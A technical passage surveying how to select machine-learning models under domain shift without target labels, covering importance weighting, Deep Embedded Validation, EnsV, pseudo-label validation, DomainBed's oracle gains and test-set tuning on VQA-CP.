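A developer without labels from the target domain may still have inputs from it. A hospital that plans to install a classifier usually has thousands of its own scans on file, and a new camera trap starts producing photographs on its first day. The main expense is paying a specialist to label them. Supporters of using these inputs argue that ignoring them wastes the only direct evidence about the new domain. The developer can check which kinds of image are common there and what each candidate model outputs for them, and both can help in choosing a model.

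Using unlabelled target inputs changes the problem from domain generalisation to domain adaptation, even if the developer trains every candidate on the training domains alone and uses the target inputs only to choose between the candidates. The resulting selection rules need no target labels, but they depend on the target inputs, so the developer has to repeat the selection for every new hospital or forest. In most of the experiments below, the candidates come from adaptation algorithms, which already use the unlabelled target inputs in training.

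### Importance weighting

Training-domain validation can go wrong because the validation set contains the wrong mixture of inputs. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed a correction in 2007, called importance-weighted cross-validation. The developer multiplies the loss on each validation example by a weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where p_S(x) is the probability of input x in the training domains and p_T(x) is its probability in the target domain. Mistakes on inputs that are more common in the target then count for more.

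The derivation, which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, is short. Let ℓ(x, y) be a candidate's loss on input x with label y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The candidate's target error is

Σ p_T(x) p_T(y|x) ℓ(x, y)

summed over all inputs and labels. Suppose that only the inputs shift, so that an input has the same probability of each label in both domains, or p_T(y|x) = p_S(y|x). Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. Replacing p_T(y|x) with p_S(y|x), then multiplying and dividing by p_S(x), gives

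Σ p_S(x) p_S(y|x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × ℓ(x, y)

which is the average of w(x) ℓ(x, y) over the training domains. The developer can estimate it from labelled training-domain examples. The division requires p_S(x) to be above zero wherever p_T(x) is, so every kind of input in the target must also occur in the training domains.

Take a camera trap whose photographs fall into two groups:

| | Day | Night |
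|---|---|---|
| Share of training-domain images | 90% | 10% |
| Share of target images | 30% | 70% |
| Weight | 1/3 | 7 |
| Error of candidate A | 5% | 40% |
| Error of candidate B | 10% | 20% |

On the training domains, A has an error of 8.5% and B has 11%, so training-domain validation selects A. The weighted error is 0.9 × ⅓ × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 40% = 29.5% for A and 17% for B, so the weighted rule selects B. These weighted errors equal the models' errors on the target.

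Weighting makes the estimate much noisier. Among 1,000 validation images, about 100 show the forest at night. One mistake on a night image adds 0.7 points to the estimated error, while one on a day image adds 0.03, so the result depends almost entirely on those 100 images. The standard error of A's weighted score is 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for its unweighted score. About 110 labelled target images would give an equally precise estimate.

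If night images made up only 1% of the training data, their weight would be 70. A single mistake on one of them would add 7 points, and the standard error for A would be 14 points, which is more than the real difference between A and B. If there were no night images at, all the weighted average would cover only the day images and put A's error at 1.5% and B's at 3%, so the developer would choose A again.

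Importance weighting can also be worse than no weighting when the relation between inputs and labels changes. In Colored MNIST, colour and shape indicate different labels on 32.5% of the pooled training images and 70% of the images in the reversed domain. The exact weights are therefore 2.15 for such images and 0.44 for the rest.

| | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training domains | 15% | 25% |
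| Importance-weighted error | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Actual target error | 90% | 25% |

The colour model's lead grows from 10 points to more than 21 because the weights give more influence to images where the cues disagree. Colour is right on about 65% of these images in the training domains, but it is nearly always wrong on them in the target.

Other label-free rules have the same problem. Another target domain could have the same images as the reversed one but with every label switched. Colour would then predict the label correctly 90% of the time and shape 25%. A developer with labelled training data and unlabelled target images would have the same data in both cases, so any fixed rule would select the same model in both and would be badly wrong in one of them.

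### Deep Embedded Validation

A developer has to estimate the weights because the true probability of a photograph is unknown. According to You and colleagues, importance-weighted cross-validation estimates them inaccurately because it fits a single normal distribution to the inputs. Large differences between the domains also make the weights unstable. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), calculates the weights from each candidate model's internal features. Many adaptation algorithms train a network to make these features similar in the two domains, so the weights should be less extreme.

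For each candidate, the developer takes these steps:

1. Set aside some labelled training-domain images for validation, and calculate the candidate's features for all images from both domains.
2. Train a small classifier to tell the features of training images from those of target images.
3. Use its output to weight the validation images. If the classifier gives an image a probability m of coming from the training domains, the weight is (1 − m)/m, multiplied by the number of training images and divided by the number of target images.
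4. Average the weighted losses, then correct for an unrepresentative sample of weights.

The correction in step 4 relies on the weights averaging exactly 1 over the whole training distribution. Suppose the 1,000 validation images in the camera-trap example happen to include 110 night images instead of 100. The average weight then rises to 1.067, and A's estimated error rises to about 32.3%. DEV measures how strongly the weighted losses rise with the weights and uses this to subtract about 2.8 points, which restores the correct 29.5%. In this example, the correction reduces the standard error from 4.3 to 3.4 points.

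You and colleagues tested DEV on VisDA, where the training images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs. They tuned one adaptation algorithm and compared the accuracy of the networks that each rule selected:

| Selection rule | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting with features from a pretrained network | 54.7% |
| Training-domain validation | 66.4% |
| DEV without the correction | 70.2% |
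| DEV | 72.4% |
| Oracle | 72.6% |

Importance weighting did much worse than no weighting. You et al. attribute this to the large difference between the pretrained features of renderings and photographs, which made the weights unstable.

DEV has been described as an unbiased estimate of target error under covariate shift, but this requires a stronger condition than its original derivation assumes. Images with the same *features* must have the same label probabilities in both domains. Because features discard information, this condition can fail even when it holds for the images. Suppose candidate A's features contain no trace of whether a photograph shows day or night. The domain classifier then can't distinguish the two domains, every weight is 1, and DEV estimates A's error at 8.5% instead of 29.5%. An algorithm that makes the features of the two domains identical therefore makes DEV equivalent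 to training-domain validation.

The same thing happens on Colored MNIST. Both colours are about equally common in every domain, so a network whose features record only colour gets a weight of 1 on every image. So does a network that records only shape. DEV therefore estimates each network's error as its training-domain error, 15% for colour and 25% for shape, and selects the colour network.

### Reverse validation

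Reverse validation tests whether a candidate's predictions on the target are good enough to train another model. The candidate first labels the target images. The developer then trains a second model on those images and labels, treating the original training domains as its target, and tests it on held-out images from those domains with their true labels. A candidate that labels the target almost at random will produce a poor second model.

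Reverse validation takes at least one extra training run per candidate. It also assumes that a model's mistakes on the target will lead to mistakes back in the training domains, which need not happen if the relation between inputs and labels has changed. On Colored MNIST, the colour model would label the target images by colour, and a second model trained on those labels would learn colour and score 85% on the training domains. A second model trained on the shape model's labels would learn shape and score 75%, so reverse validation would select the colour model.

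### Entropy-type scores

Some rules ignore the labelled data and score only a candidate's predictions on the target. The simplest uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a network gives class c a probability p_c, the entropy of its prediction is

−Σ p_c log p_c

summed over the classes. With two classes, this is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% each, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and zero for complete certainty. The developer selects the candidate with the lowest average entropy on the target images. This works if confident candidates tend to be accurate there. But a network that assigns every image to one class with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy.

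InfoMax rewards a network for using all the classes as well as for making confident predictions. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With two classes, a network that confidently puts every image in the same class scores zero, while one that confidently puts half the images in each class scores 0.69. InfoMax therefore works best when the classes are about equally common in the target domain, and it can penalise an accurate candidate when they are not.

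Two related scores are soft neighbourhood density (SND), which measures whether target images with similar features receive similar predictions, and Corr-C, which measures how certain and varied the predictions are across classes. None of these scores changes when only the target labels change. A network that relies on colour can be as certain, and divide the images as evenly between classes, when colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time as when it does so 90% of the time.

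### EnsV and the worst candidate

*Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposes EnsV, a method that compares the candidates with one another. EnsV averages the class probabilities that all the candidates give each target image, treats the most probable class as the correct label, and selects the candidate that agrees with these labels most often. It needs no training data, density estimates or further training.

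The theoretical support for EnsV is an inequality about log loss, which is −log of the probability that a model gives the correct class. The logarithm is concave, so the loss of the averaged prediction can't exceed the candidates' average loss, which can't exceed the worst candidate's loss. Both inequalities are strict if the candidates differ. Hu and colleagues conclude that EnsV is certain to avoid the worst candidate.

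The inequality doesn't prove this, because it applies to the ensemble, not to the candidate that most resembles it. Suppose that 15 of 20 candidates on Colored MNIST follow colour and five follow shape, each giving its preferred class a probability of 90%. When the cues disagree, the average gives the class indicated by colour a probability of 70%. The ensemble has a lower log loss than the colour models because it is less certain when it is wrong. But it still predicts the class that colour indicates on every image, so the colour models agree with it 100% of the time and the shape models 30%. EnsV therefore selects a colour model, which is the worse kind. EnsV does not assume covariate shift, but it does assume that most candidates don't make the same mistakes.

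Hu and colleagues also counted how often each rule selected the worst candidate. In the *closed-set* tasks both domains have the same classes, while in the *partial-set* tasks the target lacks some of the training classes. The last column gives the selected models' mean accuracy on Office-Home across six adaptation algorithms. Always taking the best candidate would have given 70.7%, and always taking the worst 60.3%.

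| Selection rule | Worst candidate, closed-set tasks | Worst candidate, partial-set tasks | Accuracy on Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain risk | 16 of 110 | 2 of 24 | 66.3% |
| Importance weighting | 15 of 110 | 3 of 24 | 66.8% |
| DEV | 9 of 110 | 1 of 24 | 68.4% |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 1 of 24 | 69.7% |
| Entropy | 15 of 131 | 7 of 24 | 68.6% |
| InfoMax | 9 of 131 | 12 of 24 | 68.8% |
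| SND | 33 of 131 | 3 of 24 | 66.0% |
| Corr-C | 80 of 131 | 4 of 24 | 61.1% |
| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 0 of 24 | 70.4% |

Picking at random among seven candidates would select the worst about 14% of the time, which is close to the rates for training-domain risk and importance weighting. InfoMax selected a poor model in half of the partial-set tasks, as expected, because it rewards models for using all the classes and several are missing in these tasks.

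These results come from EnsV's own developers, and its lead over reverse validation is small. Reverse validation picked the worst candidate in 1.8% of tasks, and a rule with the same rate would have about a 9% chance of never picking it in 131 independent tasks. EnsV's advantage over the entropy-type scores is much clearer. In 17 *source-free* tasks, where the algorithm adapts a trained network without the original training data, entropy and InfoMax each picked the worst candidate 16 times and EnsV never did. Many source-free algorithms train the network to make confident predictions, so a score that rewards confidence probably favours networks in which this training has gone too far.

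*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023), an earlier benchmark, had shown how unreliable such scores can be. It tested 15 criteria on six adaptation algorithms and 21 domain shifts. It split each target domain into training, validation and test parts, so that no network or score used the test images. SND selected networks with a mean accuracy of 34.5%, compared with 69.9% for the oracle. The best criterion, which measures how well a network's predicted classes match the clusters in its features, reached 66.3%. Training-domain accuracy, also one of the 15, reached 65.6% without using any target inputs for selection.

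### Pseudo-label validation

A developer can also make substitute labels with a separate model. *Pseudo-labels* are a model's predictions used in place of true labels. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, describe this procedure:

1. Split the labelled training-domain data into two halves.
2. Train the candidates on one half and a separate *imputation model* on the other.
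3. Use the imputation model to predict a label for every target input.
4. Select the candidate with the lowest loss against these predictions.

For classification, the imputation model outputs class probabilities instead of definite labels. If it treated a class with 70% probability as certain, the rule would favour overconfident candidates.

*Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (ICML 2026) uses the same idea and proves an *oracle inequality* for it, which bounds how much worse the selected candidate can be than the best one. This bound depends mainly on the bias of the pseudo-labels and much less on their variance.

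Random errors in pseudo-labels affect both candidates' scores about equally when two models are compared, while a systematic error shifts the comparison towards one of them. Suppose that the true probability of a class is 0.75 for a group of target inputs, and that one candidate predicts 0.6 and another 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.0225 and 0.0025, so the second is better by 0.02. If half of the pseudo-labels are 0.55 and half are 0.95, they are individually poor but correct on average. The candidates' squared losses become 0.0625 and 0.0425, and the second is still better by 0.02. If every pseudo-label is 0.65 instead, each one is closer to the truth, but the losses become 0.0025 and 0.0225 and the worse candidate is chosen.

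Weill and Wang therefore recommend giving the imputation model the smallest penalty in the candidates' range, which makes its labels noisier but less biased. A developer would normally choose the penalty that minimises the model's prediction error, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

Their guarantees cover kernel versions of linear, logistic and Poisson regression, which are flexible but mathematically tractable. They require covariate shift, target inputs within the range of the training data, and a model that can represent the true relation between inputs and labels. The ICML paper also reports that the rule tracks target error when fine-tuning deep networks. Weill and Wang state that their guarantees do not hold if the relation between inputs and labels changes, because the pseudo-labels may then be biased. On Colored MNIST, an accurate imputation model would label the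 target images by colour, so the colour model would get an almost perfect score.

### Physical simulations

Covariate shift is hard to verify for photographs, but some simulations are certain to meet one of the two conditions for importance weighting, that the same inputs give the same output in both domains. In *SIMSHIFT* (2026), Setinek, Galletti and colleagues trained networks to imitate slow engineering simulations of hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. A network receives inputs such as the thickness and temperature of a metal slab and predicts the resulting strain. The physics is the same in both domains, so the condition holds.

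However, the benchmark does not meet the requirement that target inputs also occur in the training domain, because it gives the two domains separate ranges of inputs. No training input can occur in the target domain, so the exact weight of every validation example is zero. A classifier that uses learned features will still produce positive weights, but the derivation does not justify trusting them.

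Setinek and colleagues combined four adaptation algorithms with training-domain validation, importance weighting, DEV and an oracle. For each of 13 pairings of dataset and network type, they report the best combination that used no target labels. It included training-domain validation in six cases, importance weighting in four and DEV in three. These combinations came close to the oracle. On the heatsinks, for example, the normalised error was 0.365, compared with 0.348 for the oracle and 0.490 without adaptation. But identifying the best combinations required target results, and no selection rule was consistently best, so a developer choosing in advance should expect a larger gap from the oracle.

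### Choosing among algorithms in medical imaging

Many tests of label-free rules compare settings of a single algorithm, but a hospital also has to choose the algorithm. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, extend the idea behind EnsV to this choice. They use each of 13 existing rules, including importance weighting, DEV and InfoMax, to pick one checkpoint per algorithm. They average these checkpoints' predictions to get a reference label for each target image, then select the candidate that agrees best with these labels. They average agreement across classes so that a common class does not dominate.

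They tested this *two-level agreement* on five transfers between brain-scan collections, for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and two between chest X-ray collections, for detecting pneumonia. Each transfer used nine algorithms, with 150 checkpoints per algorithm.

| Selection rule | Mean balanced accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Best single rule (a variant of DEV) | 81.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all checkpoints | 83.0% |
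| Two-level agreement | 84.5% |
| Oracle | 90.8% |

Agreement with the average of all checkpoints is almost the same rule as EnsV, so its result is useful evidence for EnsV from a group that did not develop it. The best single rule of the 13 also had an advantage in this comparison, because it can be identified only from the target results.

The 6.4-point gap between two-level agreement and the oracle is probably overstated. The oracle chose among 1,350 checkpoints using the same target images used to report its accuracy, so that accuracy includes selection noise. One brain scan collection has 391 subjects in five parts, or about 78 per part, so an accuracy near 93% on one part has a standard error of about 3 points. But selection noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because two-level agreement still scored 7.6 points below the oracle on the children's X-rays, which have about 1,170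 images in each part.

The individual rules had less favourable results in a larger study by the same group, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), which tested the 13 rules on 11 transfers, including some between two types of retinal image. Even using the target labels to pick the best rule for each transfer, accuracy averaged 6.4 points below the oracle. A rule that ranked one algorithm's checkpoints well could fail on another's. On one retinal transfer, a score related to InfoMax had a rank correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. On one pair of brain scan collections, training-domain risk had a correlation of 0.57 within a single algorithm, but −0.04 among the ten checkpoints it scored highest from each algorithm.

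The largest gap, 10.6 points, occurred in a transfer from a collection in which 23% of the X-rays show pneumonia to a collection of children's X-rays in which 73% do. This difference alone can violate the covariate shift assumption. An X-ray equally typical of patients with and without pneumonia has a 23% chance of showing the disease in the first collection and a 73% chance in the second. But the gap in the opposite direction was only 3.0 points, so the change in proportions can't be the whole explanation.

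The study also includes a transfer, between two other X-ray collections, on which agreement between candidates would be a poor guide. The averaged predictions of the nominated checkpoints had a balanced accuracy of 55.1%, when guessing gives 50% and the best checkpoint reached 82.9%. Two-level agreement builds its reference labels from the same kind of average, but its developers tested it on these collections only in the opposite direction, where the average was 81.3% accurate. A hospital without labels would not know whether its own average was accurate or close to guessing.

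## How much test-domain selection raises reported results

In the ICLR version of DomainBed, ERM averages 66.6% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with test-domain validation (the oracle). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report this gain as 2.3 points in their text, but their table implies 2.1. The gain comes entirely from access to the test domain during model selection. It is an average over seven datasets, and few of them have a gain close to it.

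### Where the gain comes from

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | ERM's gain, in points | Mean gain for all 14 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 57.8% | +6.3 | +8.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.6% | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.7% | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 66.4% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 53.0% | +6.9 | +5.7 |
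| DomainNet | 40.9% | 41.3% | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Average | 66.6% | 68.7% | +2.1 | +2.2 |

Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita account for 90% of ERM's gain from test-domain selection. The gain averages 0.3 points over the other five datasets, and most of that comes from PACS.

The gain on Colored MNIST has little practical value because nearly all of it comes from the reversed domain, where ERM stays far below chance accuracy even with test-domain selection. That domain accounts for 0.9 points of the 2.1-point gain in the overall average.

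The gain on Terra Incognita is more meaningful. ERM improves at all four cameras, by 9.6 points at location 100, 7.2 at location 38, 3.2 at location 43 and 7.5 at location 46. The other thirteen algorithms also improve on this dataset, by 2.9 to 9.8 points. The oracle's results also vary less between repeats. ERM's standard errors at the four cameras are 1.4 to 4.4 points with training-domain validation and 0.5 to 1.1 with the oracle. ERM's 20 candidates apparently differ a lot in accuracy at a new camera, and accuracy at the training cameras is a poor guide to which ones are good. One likely reason is that a camera trap always faces the same scene, so held-out photographs from a training camera have the same background as those the network learned from.

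Poor selection can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. On Terra Incognita, MMD has the lowest accuracy with training-domain validation, at 42.2%. With oracle selection it reaches 52.0%, one point below ERM, and the gap between the best and worst algorithms shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.9.

Zaveri found a regret of only 0.9 points, but this was on VLCS and Office-Home, where the oracle gains almost nothing in DomainBed either. On Terra Incognita he tested only the settings that some selection rule had chosen, so the regret there is unknown, and it may not be as small for developers working with camera traps.

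On Office-Home, oracle selection gives slightly worse results than training-domain validation for ten of the fourteen algorithms. The oracle ranks candidates on about 780 images per target domain, while training-domain validation uses about 2,300 images pooled from the other three domains. Training-domain validation can also select an earlier checkpoint.

On DomainNet, the oracle does worse than training-domain validation for IRM (by 5.9 points) and VREx (by 3.5), while the other twelve algorithms gain between 0 and 0.5 points from it. Small samples can't explain the two losses, because DomainNet's target validation sets contain almost 20,000 images on average. The cause may be the warm-up that both algorithms have before their penalty takes full effect, which lasts between 1 and 10,000 steps depending on the setting. Training-domain validation can select a network from this early period,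 whereas the oracle has to use the final one. Chance may also contribute, because the average accuracies of the two algorithms under the two selection methods have standard errors between 2.8 and 5.1 points.

### How the rule changes the ranking

An access gain of two points is large compared with the differences between algorithms. With training-domain validation, the averages of twelve of the fourteen algorithms differ by at most 2.1 points. None of them beats ERM by a statistically significant margin under any of the three selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of these algorithms behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty of zero, so their results should be similar.

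The order of the overall averages is fairly stable. CORAL comes first under both rules, ahead of ERM by 0.9 points with training-domain validation and 0.5 with the oracle, and IRM and MMD are among the lowest three under both. On individual datasets, the winner often changes:

| Dataset | Best with training-domain validation | Best with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ARM, 56.2% | IRM, 67.7% |
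| Rotated MNIST | ARM, 98.2% | ARM, 98.1% |
| VLCS | CORAL, 78.8% | C-DANN, 79.9% |
| PACS | SagNet, 86.3% | MMD and VREx, 87.2% |
| Office-Home | CORAL, 68.7% | CORAL, 68.4% |
| Terra Incognita | SagNet, 48.6% | Mixup, 54.4% |
| DomainNet | CORAL, 41.5% | CORAL, 41.8% |

Some of these changes mean little. On PACS, SagNet leads CORAL by 0.1 points with training-domain validation, and repeating the experiment could easily reverse their order.

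On Colored MNIST the change is far too large to be chance. IRM leads ERM by 0.5 points with training-domain validation and by 9.9 with the oracle. It trails ARM by 4.2 points under the first rule and leads it by 4.5 under the second. ARM's strength is on the 90% domain, when the 80% and 10% domains are used for training. It scores 82.0% there, more than the 75% that shape alone allows. ARM gives the classifier a summary of the domain, so the network can probably learn to follow colour in one training domain and reverse it in the other. This skill helps on the training domains, so training-domain validation can detect it. IRM's advantage is on the reversed domain, and detecting it requires target labels. A developer without target labels would therefore do better with ARM, even though IRM can produce the better network.

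### Comparing results obtained under different rules

The access gain does the most damage when a paper gives it to one algorithm and not to the other. VREx, the algorithm that penalises differences in error between domains, is an example:

| Comparison | VREx | ERM | VREx's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with training-domain validation | 65.6% | 66.6% | −1.0 |
| Both with the oracle | 68.2% | 68.7% | −0.5 |
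| VREx with the oracle, ERM without it | 68.2% | 66.6% | +1.6 |

VREx scores below ERM when both are selected on the training domains and when both are selected on the test domain. It scores 1.6 points above ERM when VREx is selected on the test domain and ERM on the training domains. That lead combines VREx's 1.0-point deficit under training-domain validation with the 2.6 points it gains from test-domain selection (−1.0 + 2.6 = 1.6). Colored MNIST accounts for 2.2 of those 2.6 points, almost all from the reversed domain.

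Comparing competitors' oracle results with ERM's training-domain validation results would make all thirteen competitors appear to beat ERM. When every method uses the same selection rule, only four have a higher average than ERM with training-domain validation, and only two with the oracle. Even MMD would appear to lead ERM by 0.3 points, although it trails by 3.3 points when both use training-domain validation and by 1.8 when both use the oracle.

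Comparing a new algorithm that uses training-domain validation with a baseline that uses oracle selection can hide a real improvement. CORAL scores 67.5% with training-domain validation, 1.2 points below ERM's oracle result, even though CORAL is ahead whenever both algorithms use the same rule.

A comparison that mixes selection methods can still support a conclusion if the results selected on the test domain are the lower ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM with the best published result on each of four datasets. ERM averaged 81.9% with training-domain validation, and the published results averaged 81.6%. Some of the earlier researchers may have tuned on test-domain data, but this would have raised their figures, so it can't explain why ERM did as well. ERM did have the advantage of a larger network than some of its competitors.

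Access gain doesn't explain every difference between a published result and a later one. The published accuracy of RSC on PACS is 87.8%. In DomainBed, RSC scores 85.2% with training-domain validation and 86.2% with the oracle, so target labels account for only 1.0 point of the 2.6-point gap. A longer search with target labels could account for more, since ERM reaches 88.0% with oracle selection from 100 settings. Differences in implementation could also contribute, and the accuracies alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

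Recent papers still use different selection rules. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses training-domain validation to evaluate a new training method on the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST. A year earlier, Do and colleagues used the oracle for POGM's main results. On these five datasets, the oracle raises ERM's average by 1.7 points, from 63.3% to 65.0%, and Terra Incognita accounts for 1.4 of those points. A table comparing the two new methods' reported results would therefore favour POGM by about 1.7 points if the oracle raises POGM's average by a similar amount.

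Two results can differ in when training stopped as well as in their selection rule. Do and colleagues stopped training POGM early, based on accuracy on the training domains, and then used target labels to choose between settings. The ERM results they compare it with come from the final checkpoint. Part of POGM's lead may therefore come from early stopping.

### Inverted answers in VQA-CP

DomainBed limits the oracle's access to the target domain, but researchers working on VQA-CP, a benchmark for visual question answering, often had no such limits. A network receives a photograph and a question about it, and chooses from a list of more than a thousand answers. It can often guess the answer without using the photograph. For example, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" is yes.

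Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") to penalise such guessing. They sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned each group at random to the training or the test part. The answer frequencies in the two parts came out almost inverted, so if the answer to most questions of one type is yes in training, it is mostly no in the test.

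The dataset has no official validation set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that almost all researchers instead used the test set to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training. Most methods also relied, deliberately or not, on knowledge of how the dataset was built.

Tuning on this test set favors models that give whichever answer was less common in training. Suppose the answer to one type of question is yes 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. Model P uses the photograph and is right 75% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Model Q does not use the photograph and always answers no. Q scores 80% on the test set, so tuning there selects Q over P. Q would score 20% on held-out training questions.

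To find out how much inversion alone could achieve, Teney and colleagues tested methods that they knew to be useless in practice. One drew answers at random, without using the photographs, according to their training frequencies for each type of question. Another also did without the photographs, but discarded the very rarest answers and inverted the frequencies of the rest, so that rare answers became likely. A third used a standard trained network's second-ranked answer to every question instead of its first.

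| Method | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Random answers, frequencies inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% |
| Standard network | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard network, top answer removed | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% |
| Best published result in each column | 72.8% | 31.1% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

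Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison by at least 10 points on yes/no questions and at least 18 points on number questions. It got almost no questions of other types right, because they have too many possible answers. Removing the network's top answer raised the network's overall accuracy but halved its accuracy on these other types.

These baselines show that a high score is possible without any understanding of the photographs. A further experiment shows how ordinary hyperparameter tuning can produce such a score. During training, Teney and colleagues also paired each question with a photograph from a different question, and penalised the network for giving the correct answer a high probability, since nothing in the photograph supported it. Several published methods use similar penalties. A moderate penalty discourages guessing from the question alone, but a strong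 one lowers the probabilities of common training answers so much that rare answers rank highest.

| Weight of the penalty | Held-out training questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |

Validating on held-out training questions would select the network without a penalty, while validating on the test set would select the one with a penalty weight of 12. The access gain is 16.6 points, and the test-selected network scores 3.4 points above the best published result. Almost all of the gain comes from question types on which inverted guessing works. On the other questions, which are hard to guess, the two networks differ by only about a quarter of a point.

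The penalty has some real benefit. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on only the other questions, every weight they tried between 2 and 6 gave an accuracy between 47.5% and 48.0%, compared with 46.0% without the penalty. The exact weight hardly mattered there, so tuning it on the test set would have gained little.

Early stopping is a second way to exploit the test set. Teney and colleagues report that tuning and early stopping have a massive influence on yes/no and number questions, but they give no separate figure for early stopping. They explain that if random answers beat a trained network, a network may do best before training or shortly after it begins. Guessing yes or no with equal probability would be right about half the time on yes/no questions, more often than the trained network's 43%. A researcher who watches test accuracy may therefore stop before the network has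 learned much. Teney and colleagues followed the common practice of reporting each trained network at its best test epoch, so even their baseline benefits.

The usual check did not reveal the problem. Researchers tested whether a method still worked on ordinary data by retraining it on VQA v2, where opposite answers such as yes and no are about equally common, so there is little to invert. With a penalty weight of 12, accuracy after retraining was 57.2%, only 2.7 points below the network without a penalty. On held-out questions from VQA-CP's own training part, which required no retraining, the same weight lowered accuracy by 10.5 points.

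Teney and colleagues therefore recommend holding out 8,000 training questions to test the same trained network on data like its training data, and judging methods only on questions in the "other" category. Accuracy on such a held-out set can't predict accuracy under the shift, but some researchers had already found the set adequate for tuning and early stopping. For future benchmarks, they recommend several pairs of training and test sets, with shifts ranging from none to extreme and with different misleading cues. Inverting the training answers would then raise accuracy on some test sets and lower it on others.

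### Results under both rules since 2025

The gap persists in recent work. In Do and colleagues' experiments, selecting models on the test domain raised the score of the best version of POGM by 4.0 points, almost twice as much as it raised ERM's in DomainBed.

Studies of activity recognition, in which a network infers what a person is doing from the motion sensors of a phone or watch, also compare the two rules. The benchmark *HAROOD* (2025) uses training-domain validation as its main rule and the oracle as its second. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by choosing a checkpoint without target labels. It compares two checkpoints from each 10,000-step training run: the one with the best average accuracy on the training domains and the one with the best accuracy on the target domain.

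How much of the gain is lost by using training-domain validation instead of test-domain validation (the oracle) depends strongly on the network. In one of two test settings, a transformer led ERM by 7.1 points with training-domain validation and by 9.1 with the oracle. In the other, it led by 5.8 and 8.5 points. It therefore kept between two thirds and four fifths of the oracle's gain. Overall, only about 53% of the gain was kept in the first setting and 26% in the second, so other networks must have kept much less. One of them was 1.0 point behind ERM with training-domain validation and 2.8 points ahead with the oracle. That reversal is evidence for the network only if ERM's best checkpoint was also used. Otherwise, the comparison is mixed in the same way as the one between VREx and ERM.

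These gaps are not directly comparable with DomainBed's, because oracle selection here could use target data at many points in each run. If the reported accuracy comes from the same recordings used to choose the model, it also includes selection noise.

Some rankings hold without the oracle. *PEER pressure* (2025) presents a method for learning from a single training domain and tunes its hyperparameters on the target test set. The paper then repeats the selection with held-out data from the training domain, and again with validation images made by altering training images. It reports that the method still beats its competitors under both rules. This supports the method more strongly than the oracle result alone, because a developer could use either rule.

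The effect of test-domain selection is less clear for large pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. Neither Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz nor Zaveri tested such models. Higher accuracy would not necessarily close the gap between selecting on the test domain and selecting on the training domains. In DomainBed, ERM has its lowest accuracy on DomainNet, where test-domain selection adds 0.4 points, and its next lowest on Terra Incognita, where it adds 6.9. The gap depends on how much the candidates differ on the target and whether the training domains reveal those differences. Researchers would have to select from the same candidates under both rules to find out whether a stronger pretrained model changes either.

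## Whether accuracy on the training domains predicts accuracy on a new one

Training-domain validation only has to rank the candidates correctly, so it works if models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on the target domain. Researchers have tested this on thousands of models, usually by plotting one accuracy against the other and calculating a correlation.

As Zaveri's experiments showed, a high correlation over all candidates doesn't guarantee a good choice. One reason is that the correlation depends heavily on how much the candidates differ in training-domain accuracy. Suppose each extra point of training-domain accuracy adds 0.8 points of target accuracy on average, and individual candidates deviate from this relation with a standard deviation of 2 points. If some candidates barely train at all, training-domain accuracy might have a standard deviation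 of 15 points, and the correlation is then 0.99. Among 20 good candidates whose training-domain accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is only 0.37, and choosing the one with the highest training-domain accuracy has an average regret of about 2.5 points of target accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

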